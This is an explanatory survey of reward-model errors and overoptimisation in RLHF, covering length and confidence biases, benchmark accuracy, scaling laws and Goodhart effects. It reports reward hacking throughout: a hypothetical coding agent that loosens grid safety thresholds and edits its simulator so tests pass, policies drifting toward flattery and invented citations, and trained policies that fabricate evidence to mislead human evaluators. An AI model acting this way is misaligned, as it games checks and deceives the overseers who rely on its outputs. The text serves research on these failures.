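| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
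| Skywork-Llama, 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths and mostly chose the correct one when it was much longer, so it was evidently responding to length. The four recent models were biased against long solutions. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that they overcorrected. Marking down a padded solution is reasonable when the alternative is concise and correct, but these models often scored a padded correct solution below a wrong one.

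This is compatible with the finding that reward models trained on Skywork data preferred longer answers to everyday questions. Those earlier models learned from an older version of the data, and concise answers may suit school mathematics better than general conversation. The direction of a length bias evidently depends on the reward model and perhaps on the task, so a fixed length penalty could correct one reward model and make another worse.

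The bias against uncertainty was more uniform. Skywork-Llama, the benchmark leader, scored an unsure wrong answer above a confident wrong one on only 0.7% of multiple-choice mathematics questions, and an unsure correct answer above a confident wrong one on only 26.5% of them. Training a policy on these scores would reward it for sounding sure whether or not it was right. The one clear exception was the AllenAI model on a set of general knowledge questions, where it scored the unsure wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time. Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers also miss more errors in assertive text, so the reward models may have learned this bias from raters, but neither study traces it through the training data.

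The order of options in a question also affected accuracy on some tasks. Skywork-Llama's accuracy on mathematics problems differed by 24.3 percentage points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last among four options listed in a sentence. The order made no difference to its accuracy on BigBench, a varied collection of reasoning tasks.

Rewards also varied slightly with how closely a response matched the style of a particular language model. Across ten language models, the correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Even a small effect could matter if a policy can raise its reward by imitating a style.

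Almost all these tests use tasks with checkable answers, a limitation Fein and colleagues acknowledge. The tests show that length, tone and order can override correctness in strong reward models' scores, but they cannot show how much these features distort scores on tasks without checkable answers, such as writing eulogies or giving career advice.

### When length is evidence of quality

A good reward model should show some correlation between length and reward, because longer answers can contain more steps, warnings and reasons, and careful raters will often prefer them for that. A recipe that includes the oven temperature, for example, is longer and better than one that leaves it out.

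Fein and colleagues' standard is that when correctness is held fixed, extra words alone should not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer. The standard does not require scores to be unrelated to length. It works for arithmetic, but for open-ended tasks it is harder to say what to hold fixed, because an added paragraph usually adds some content, and raters are supposed to judge whether that content is useful.

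Published correlations between reward and length should also be read with care because some pool responses to different prompts, and so include the arbitrary constant that a reward model may add for each prompt. On the responses in one large benchmark, these pooled correlations ranged from 0.27 for Skywork-Llama to 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses to the same prompt, using a different set of general requests, the correlations across the five reward models averaged only 0.10 in absolute value. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but the second is more relevant to training and best-of-n sampling, which compare responses to the same prompt.

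### Measuring accuracy

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. *RewardBench* (2024) made this a standard test. Its prompts cover chat, reasoning and safety, and each has one chosen and one rejected response. Strong reward models soon scored close to the maximum.

Malik and colleagues designed a harder successor, RewardBench 2, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. In most of its six domains, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The researchers mostly chose the good response by checking it instead of asking people which they preferred. Programs check whether a response follows an exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter u. Two language models have to agree on whether a response is factually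 accurate. For general requests, the bad responses are answers to a slightly altered prompt, so they miss the point of the original.

The sixth domain, Ties, tests the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Its questions have several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3 points, "green" 2.5 and "brown" 2.4. The order is acceptable because both correct answers score higher than the wrong one. But the reward model loses marks because the gap between the two correct answers is 0.5 points, while the gap between "green" and "brown" is only 0.1. In training, these scores would reward the policy more for changing its answer from "green" to "red" than for correcting "brown" to "green".

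Skywork-Llama came first in the published results with an average of 84.1%, and Fein and colleagues still described it as the leader in 2026. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic and 96.7% on safety, but 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on following exact instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model used as a judge, averaged 79.5%. Fein and colleagues report 89.4% for Skywork-Llama on the same benchmark, probably because they averaged the results differently. The official score counts each domain equally. Counting each prompt equally would raise Skywork-Llama's score to about 89%, because the hardest domains have the fewest prompts.

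A reward model can have a high average score and still have a specific weakness. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scored 96.6% on the original RewardBench. On RM-Bench, which varies style separately from content, it scored 92.8% when the better response was also the more elaborately formatted one, but 52.4%, barely above guessing, when the better response was the plainer one. They also give an example in which a smaller reward model compared a correct, plain explanation of why leaves change colour with a false one that had bold text and an enthusiastic opening, and attributed the change to an invented "autumn hormone". The model scored the two almost equally, giving −3.0312 to the false explanation and −3.0468 to the true one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this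 gap predicts that raters would choose the false explanation 50.4% of the time.

Benchmarks also reflect what their designers could check. A reward model can be very good at recognising off-topic answers and still be unable to tell which of two competent stories is better. The standard reward models in *Beyond Correctness*, for example, did barely better than guessing on creative texts.

### Why accuracy is an incomplete guide

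A reward model's accuracy predicts well how good a policy it will produce through best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked. This makes sense because best-of-n sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses.

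Accuracy predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. The same researchers trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. Very inaccurate reward models gave worse policies, but those that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% on the benchmark gave policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, because their developers had built them from a different language model than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a successful reward model's training recipe instead of reusing the model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found that among top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

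Razin and colleagues offer a partial explanation. A policy learns from differences between the rewards of the responses it writes. If a reward model gives those responses nearly the same score, the policy has little to learn from, even if the model ranks them perfectly.

A less accurate reward model can at first improve a policy faster than a perfectly accurate one. Suppose a policy writes a warm eulogy half the time, a flat one half the time, and an insulting one almost never. One reward model scores them 1, 0.98 and −1, which ranks them correctly. A second scores them 1, −1 and −0.8, which wrongly ranks the insulting eulogy above the flat one, so it gets only two of the three pairs right. But how fast the policy learns to favour the warm eulogy depends mainly on the gap between the scores of the two common responses. That gap is 0.02 under the first model and 2 under the second, so the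 policy at first improves about a hundred times as fast with the second. Multiplying all the first model's scores by 100 would make up the difference in speed, but it would also widen the gap between the warm and insulting eulogies to about 200 points. Developers usually put reward models on a common overall scale, and these two already have the same range.

Reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt, limits how fast the policy can improve. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold reduction in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long. Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that improves one policy quickly may improve another slowly. This may be one reason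 reward models do not transfer well between policies.

In the main experiment, researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models. They made one of these rank responses exactly as the gold reward did, but with smaller differences between scores. The gold reward rose considerably more slowly with this model than with others that ranked only 59–66% of the policy's pairs correctly. After one pass through the data, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in gold reward, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Early in training, the policy improved faster with some imperfect reward models than with the gold reward itself.

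These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. The less accurate models also lost their advantage with longer training, because the gold reward levelled off sooner under imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. Accuracy matters more as training continues, while variance mostly affects how quickly the policy improves at the start.

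Even a reward model with a tiny average error can produce a bad policy. Suppose it scores every response correctly except those with invented citations, which make up one in 10,000 of the base policy's responses. Responses with invented citations are worth −1 but get a score of 1, while all others are worth 0 and get a score of 0. The average error is only 0.0002 points, and a test on random pairs of the base policy's responses would include an invented citation in only about one pair in 5,000. But with β = 0.1, the optimal policy invents citations 69% of the time. Its responses are worth −0.69 on average, while a policy that never invented citations would average 0. This shortfall from the best achievable result is called regret.

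The two averages differ because the test measures error on the base policy's responses, while the regret depends on what the trained policy writes. Training can multiply the average error by as much as the largest factor by which it raises any response's probability. In this example that factor is about 6,900, which turns an error of 0.0002 into one of 1.4. With β = 1, the factor would be less than 3, and the same reward model would be almost harmless.

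## What happens when a model is optimised against an imperfect reward

Optimisation selects for responses that the reward model overrates, so the errors that matter in training can be much larger than the model's average error. Suppose a policy writes 100 equally good answers, and the reward model's errors on them follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The errors roughly cancel out across all 100 answers, but the highest-scoring answer is the one the reward model overrates most, by about 1.25 points on average. With 10,000 such answers, the highest score will be about 1.9 points too high on average, even though the reward model is no less accurate.

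Exaggerated scores do not by themselves make a policy worse. In this example, the developer gets an answer as good as any other but overestimates its quality. Overoptimisation does more harm because the gold reward falls while the proxy reward still rises, so the developer would have got a better policy by stopping earlier. This is a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

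### An experiment with an artificial rater

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation in language models. Measuring the gold reward at many stages of optimisation, for many reward models, would have required an impractical number of human judgements, so they replaced the human raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used its scores as the gold reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

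The researchers then optimised a policy against each proxy, both by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning with PPO. They set the base policy's average reward to zero and scaled the gold rewards to a variance of 1. As optimisation continued, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell.

One of the prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a small proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Out of 100, it scored a rambling description of a tornado highest, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The gold reward on this prompt later recovered. Results on single prompts are erratic, and the rise and fall in gold reward is clear only in averages over many prompts.

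### Two scaling laws

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas described the average gold reward. They measured distance from the base policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-n sampling,

gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

and for reinforcement learning,

gold reward = d · (a − b · log d)

The numbers a and b come from fitting the formula to the results, and they differ between methods. Roughly, a is how much the policy improves per unit of distance, and b is how quickly that rate declines.

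The best-of-n formula has its peak where its slope, a − 2b · d, is zero. This gives

- distance at the peak: d = a / 2b
- gold reward at the peak: a² / 4b

The gold reward returns to zero at d = a / b, which is twice the peak's distance and four times its KL divergence. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats. A developer would reach it with about 150 samples per answer and gain one standard deviation of gold reward. This gain would disappear at 16 nats, although reaching that point would take about 24 million samples per answer.

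For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b · log d, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. The peak is therefore at

- distance: d = exp(a/b − 1)
- gold reward: b · exp(a/b − 1)

If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the gain in gold reward peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 (a KL divergence of 7.4 nats) and falls to zero at about 55 nats. Because b appears inside an exponential, a modest reduction in b moves the peak to a much larger d.

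Neither formula is derived from a theory. The one for reinforcement learning cannot hold very close to the base policy, where it implies an infinite slope, but Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives fitted worse. The best-of-n formula passed a stronger test, because they chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

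The formulas do not show which method is better at a given KL divergence. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the base policy than best-of-n sampling does for the same improvement, and also moves further before the gold reward declines. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger increase in proxy reward to match best-of-n sampling, but it eventually reached a higher gold reward.

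### What moves the peak

Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the gold reward fell. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient *a* could be kept the same for every size of reward model, while the coefficient *b* decreased smoothly as the reward model grew. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak gold reward for one size from the results for others.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons produced no higher gold reward than one pass, while a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons did substantially better.

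Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The comparison covers only two sizes, so it may miss a trend.

The formula for reinforcement learning also suggests that collecting fresh comparisons during training would help. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each one. If a and b stay the same and the gains from each stage add up, each stage contributes (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)), and the total exceeds that of a single run by b · d · log k. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail for very large k because the formula does not hold at very short distances.

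Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimisation and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, varied the weight of the KL penalty, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the base policy. Under weak penalties, the policy often performed best after a quarter of the training data.

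Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a formula of the best-of-n type fitted them about equally well. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once. This is compatible with the weak effect of policy size in the earlier experiment, because in direct preference optimisation the policy also serves as the reward model, so a smaller policy is also a smaller reward model.

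### How much improvement the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of additional comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their formula, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the maximum divergence allowed between the policy and the base policy, in nats.

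Their argument uses a simplified model. There is a large set of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each prompt makes a random share p of these responses suitable. A developer compares M pairs without knowing the rewards or the prompt in advance, and then has to select a suitable response. The gain over the base policy's average satisfies

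gain ≤ s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof gives two limits on the gain, one of which comes from the cap on divergence from the base policy. A base policy that is independent of the rewards produces responses with average reward. Raising the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation s by g requires a divergence of at least g² / (2s²) nats, so a policy limited to K nats can gain at most s · √(2K).

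The other limit comes from the number of comparisons. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM will suit the prompt. The developer has learned nothing about responses outside the comparisons, so selecting one of those gives an average result. Even if the comparisons revealed the exact reward of every response they covered, the most the developer could do is pick the best suitable one. The best of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most about s · √(2 log N), which gives the term with log(1 + 2pM).

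Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to this bound. The developer picks about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which reveals their complete ranking. Since the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, the best of these responses achieves a gain within a factor of about √2 of the bound when M is large. The result keeps the same form when labels are noisy, because each response is compared many times and its share of wins becomes reliable.

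The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. If p is 1 and the divergence budget is large enough, going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises log(pM) from 9.2 to 13.8, which raises the bound by a factor of √1.5, or about 22% (21% with the exact expression, log(1 + 2pM)). To benefit, the developer would also have to raise the budget from about 9 to 14 nats. If p is 0.01, meaning that only one response in a hundred suits a given prompt, the same increase in data takes log(pM) from 4.6 to 9.2 and raises the bound by about 41%. Nobody knows the value of p for a real dataset, so developers can use the theory to judge how fast the budget should grow with the data, but not how large it should be.

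To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n sampling achieved at any n. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The √(log M) fit remained good for the larger proxies (97–99%) and for noisy labels (95–96%).

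These results show convincingly that returns to data diminish quickly, but they are less decisive about the exact formula. A line in log M fitted the smallest proxy's results about as well as √(log M) did. Over the range tested, √(log M) is nearly a straight line in log M, deviating by at most about 4% of its total rise. The square root fitted the larger proxies' results better, by small but statistically significant margins. The researchers also reweighted the same responses to approximate the optimal policy under a KL penalty and got similar results, but they did not train a policy.

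The theory limits how much optimisation can raise the gold reward, but it does not predict a decline. Its proof uses a proxy that scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Optimising such a proxy harder can stop producing gains, but it cannot lower the expected gold reward, because the proxy's scores are right on average for whatever responses the policy selects. Real reward models evidently lack this property.

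### Why the gold reward falls

Gao and colleagues discuss possible causes using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of Goodhart effects as regressional, extremal, causal or adversarial.

A regressional effect occurs when the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, as in the example of 100 equally good answers. If both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, a response with a given proxy reward has an expected gold reward of

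proxy reward × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance. When the two variances are equal, half of any high score is noise, so a response that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. The table shows the result of best-of-n sampling when both variances are 1.

| n | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
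| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

Each tenfold increase in n brings a smaller gain, and the proxy reward exceeds the gold reward by a growing amount. But the gold reward never falls, because it rises by a fixed share of every increase in the proxy. Independent normal noise therefore cannot explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

An extremal effect can make the gold reward fall while the proxy reward rises. Suppose every answer in the training data has fewer than 500 words, and within this range each extra 100 words adds 1 point of quality. The reward model learns to add a point per 100 words at any length, but beyond 500 words each extra 100 lowers quality by a point. Optimisation that lengthens answers from 300 to 500 words raises both rewards from 3 to 5. At 800 words the proxy reward is 8, but the gold reward is 2, less than at the start. Gao and colleagues believe that effects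 of this kind were mostly responsible for the decline in gold reward and for the size of b in their formulas, but they did not test this separately.

A causal effect arises when the proxy relies on a shortcut such as length. A policy can then raise the proxy reward, but not the gold reward, by adding words without adding information. Gao and colleagues expected this to look much like a regressional effect in their results. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which an adversarial effect would require, and warned that the scaling laws might not hold for models that could.

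### Errors with heavy tails

Noise can be more damaging if its distribution has a heavy tail, so that it occasionally takes extreme values. A tail is heavy if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Financial returns have heavy tails, whereas a normal distribution has light ones.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail to prevent reward hacking when the reward's error is heavy-tailed. The paper treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. If the error has a heavy tail and quality does not, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, yet are hardly better than it in true quality.

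Such a policy almost always behaves like the base policy but occasionally gives a response with an enormous error. Suppose the error in a base policy response exceeds t points with probability 1/t³. A policy that gives responses with errors above 1,000 points 1% of the time raises its average reward by at least 10 points, but moves only about 0.15 nats from the base policy. A policy that gives responses with errors above a million points once in 100,000 times also gains at least 10 points, but moves only about 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a policy would have to move at least 50 nats to gain 10 points from error.

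The formula for the optimal policy also fails when the proxy reward has a heavy tail. It multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward / β), and the sum of these products, Z(x), is then infinite for every β. A real language model can write only finitely many texts within its length limit, so its rewards have a maximum, but a large enough maximum causes the same problem in practice. Clipping high rewards would prevent this. However, a trading system would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if its losses were clipped.

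Kwa and colleagues found no sign of heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models. The larger one, Starling 7B, gave approximately normally distributed rewards to 16,000 texts from a Llama model. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences also found little that a policy could exploit. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the base policy and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. These results cover only two models from before 2025, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Light-tailed rewards also suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

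Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's quality without limit. They also give a counterexample to show that this can fail when the error depends on quality. In it, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes no errors on responses with quality below −1 or above 1. On the mediocre responses in between, its errors are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. Keeping only responses with a reward of at least 1 gives an average quality of 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers the average to 0.34, because most of the remaining responses are mediocre ones with large positive errors. As the threshold rises further, the average climbs back towards 1, not towards 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because the better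 mediocre responses need smaller errors to reach the threshold. It still does not grow without limit, as it would if the error were independent.

Dependence between error and quality is also their preferred explanation for the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The responses that a reward model overrates most may have features that make them bad, as the 800-word answer does. They acknowledge it is also possible that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones did not.

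Other researchers disagree about how much dependence between quality and error matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption of independence and conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when quality and error both have light tails. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, in which both tails are light and dependence determines whether further optimisation keeps improving quality.

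### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

A KL penalty limits how much a policy can gain from light-tailed error. If the errors on the base policy's responses are normal with standard deviation s, a policy K nats away can raise its average error by at most s · √(2K), the same expression that limits its gain in quality. If s is 0.5 and K is 10, the proxy reward can overstate quality by at most about 2.2 points on average.

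The penalty depends only on how far probabilities have moved, so it does not steer the policy towards real improvements. Making a rare bad response common incurs the same penalty as making an equally rare good one common. Some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting either reward, while others alter its behaviour greatly but increase the divergence only slightly. A penalty with β = 0.1 did not prevent the invented citations in the earlier example.

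Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping. A larger β made training settle closer to the base policy, but at any given distance from it, the gold reward was about the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. The penalty allowed a higher proxy reward at each distance, which widened the gap between the two rewards, so they ran all their other reinforcement learning experiments without it. PPO also limits how much the policy changes in each update. This seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, but they could not explain why.

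When the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, even a strict limit on KL divergence does not guarantee a good policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that useless policies with high rewards exist near the base policy. They do not show that training would produce such policies, but they argue that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF succeeds with imperfect rewards. In practice, developers also depend on how the reward model's errors are distributed, and on stopping training before the policy exploits the worst of them.

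### Optimisation by very capable systems

Overoptimising a chatbot's reward does only mild harm in these experiments, because the result is worse answers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that much more capable systems would cause catastrophes if their rewards depended only on outcomes. In one example, a coding agent manages the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. The operator could correct the reward for this case, but there may be too many such loopholes to anticipate.

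Marklund and colleagues compare doing nothing useful with optimising the wrong thing. A robot with random settings falls over and harms nobody. A supremely capable robot that pursues an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit it, almost certainly with terrible results. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels, and prove that avoiding one requires

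information in the proxy about the true reward ≥ D / q

where D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The number q is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the most attainable outcome.

D is divided by q because the developer sets the reward before the agent has learned what is possible. The agent may be unable to reach any given safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify roughly 1/q of them. For example, if one outcome in a thousand is safe and the developer wants a safe result at least half the time, D is about 4 bits. If each outcome is attainable in one environment in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so a developer using comparisons alone would need at least 4 million of them.

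Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures for a coding agent, with terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. But the size of D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how much data it takes to describe one. It reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare among all possible outcomes.

The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but a reward model is useful only because it generalises. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes with identical values, and argue that this helps little if the outcomes in each group tend to be attainable in the same environments. They leave generalisation between groups, such as learning that blackouts are bad wherever they happen, to future work. The bits also don't all have to come from comparisons, since a reward model starts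 from a language model that has already learned a lot about human preferences from text.

They acknowledge two further limits. The theorem covers objectives that the developer fixes in advance, and continuing feedback could correct a bad one. The theorem also assumes an agent that knows its environment and maximises the proxy perfectly, while developers stop training current systems early, and these systems do not explicitly optimise a reward once deployed. The argument also applies more directly to agents than to writing assistants, because a chatbot's reward model scores text rather than outcomes in the world.

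Aouad and colleagues use a similar model, but with a different assumption about what happens when the proxy gives no guidance. In their model, an arbitrary response is then as good as the base policy's average, whereas in Marklund and colleagues' model an arbitrary outcome is much worse than inaction. Language is closer to Marklund and colleagues' model in one respect, because most possible strings of words are gibberish, while most of a base policy's responses make sense. Responses can therefore get much worse if a policy moves far enough from the base policy by exploiting the proxy's errors.

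Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can help, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". For any limit on how much information a proxy may contain, however small, there is a proxy within that limit that does better than an uninformed policy when optimised with some strength of KL penalty. This holds provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The result does not guarantee that a particular developer's reward model is such a proxy, or establish how strong the penalty should be.

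### Mistakes in the gold reward

All the scaling experiments use a model in place of the raters. Its gold reward is correct by definition, which isolates reward model error but makes rater error impossible to detect. For the riddle about holes and water, for example, the best of 30,000 responses described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability" that lets water in and causes damage. The gold model gave this a reward of 0.55, compared with 0.48 for "A sponge". By the experiment's measure, the extra optimisation improved the answer, although most people would say it replaced the right answer with a wrong one.

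Gao and colleagues name the use of a gold reward model in place of human judgement as the main limitation of their work, and note that reward models tend to make similar mistakes. Their proxies and gold model both came from the GPT-3 family, so the proxies may have tracked the gold reward more closely than they would have tracked human judgement. Aouad and colleagues reduced this problem by using proxies from a different family than the gold model, but their gold reward still came from a model.

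If a policy learns to write answers that appeal to raters without being correct, a gold model that shares the raters' weaknesses will give those answers higher scores. True quality could therefore start to fall before the gold reward does.

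## When human approval and correctness come apart

Even a reward model that predicted its raters perfectly would teach a policy to exploit their mistakes. If raters choose a confident wrong answer over a cautious correct one 60% of the time, an accurate reward model has to score the wrong answer 0.41 points higher. If the base policy gives the two answers equally often, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 gives the wrong one 98% of the time.

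Flattery can spread in the same way. If raters slightly prefer replies that agree with the user, the policy will learn to agree almost every time, even if every rater knows the facts.

### Why the gap is visible only when the answers are known

Ratings alone cannot show whether a policy is improving or only becoming more convincing. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so overall approval is 60%. After training, overall approval rises to 70%. This could happen because 75% of the answers are now correct, with raters approving correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before. It could also happen if still only half of the answers are correct, but the wrong ones have become persuasive enough that raters approve 60% of them.

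Researchers can distinguish these cases only if they know which answers are correct. They therefore use tasks with an answer key, hide the key from the raters and compare the raters' verdicts with it.

For open-ended tasks, developers have to extrapolate from such experiments, which is most reasonable when the missing ground truth is a hidden fact. Someone judging medical advice can approve a plausible mistake just as someone judging a reading test can, but only the test has an answer key that would reveal it. Extrapolating makes less sense for jokes, because the approval of the right audience is close to what the developer wants.

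A developer can also plant errors in open-ended answers, for example by changing a date in a eulogy, and count how many raters notice. This gives a lower limit on what raters miss. Optimisation favours errors that raters overlook, so planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a trained policy makes.

### An experiment with time-limited evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small policies with 7 billion parameters each. They trained one to answer questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained the other to solve programming problems from APPS, which has an average of 34 unit tests per problem.

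For the reading test, the researchers used two reward models in separate training runs. The task-specific one learned from people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two language models. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest unit tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The rule's results correlated at 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

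The researchers then asked 35 people experienced in reading and question answering to judge answers to the reading test. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and no one in either group knew whether an answer or program came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

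| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly changed. The last column covers only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there does not come from a change in which questions the policy failed.

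With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. If about half the answers were correct throughout, the approval and error figures imply that evaluators also approved about 10 percentage points fewer of the correct answers, so they had not simply become more lenient.

Lack of effort does not explain the results. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy than on earlier ones (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people. With only ten people judging programs, though, the increase in errors on that task was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

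The trained policies made mistakes that were harder to catch. On the reading test, both the original and the trained policy invented evidence, but the original's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and it sometimes switched sides halfway through an argument. The trained policy's arguments were more consistent. In one, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

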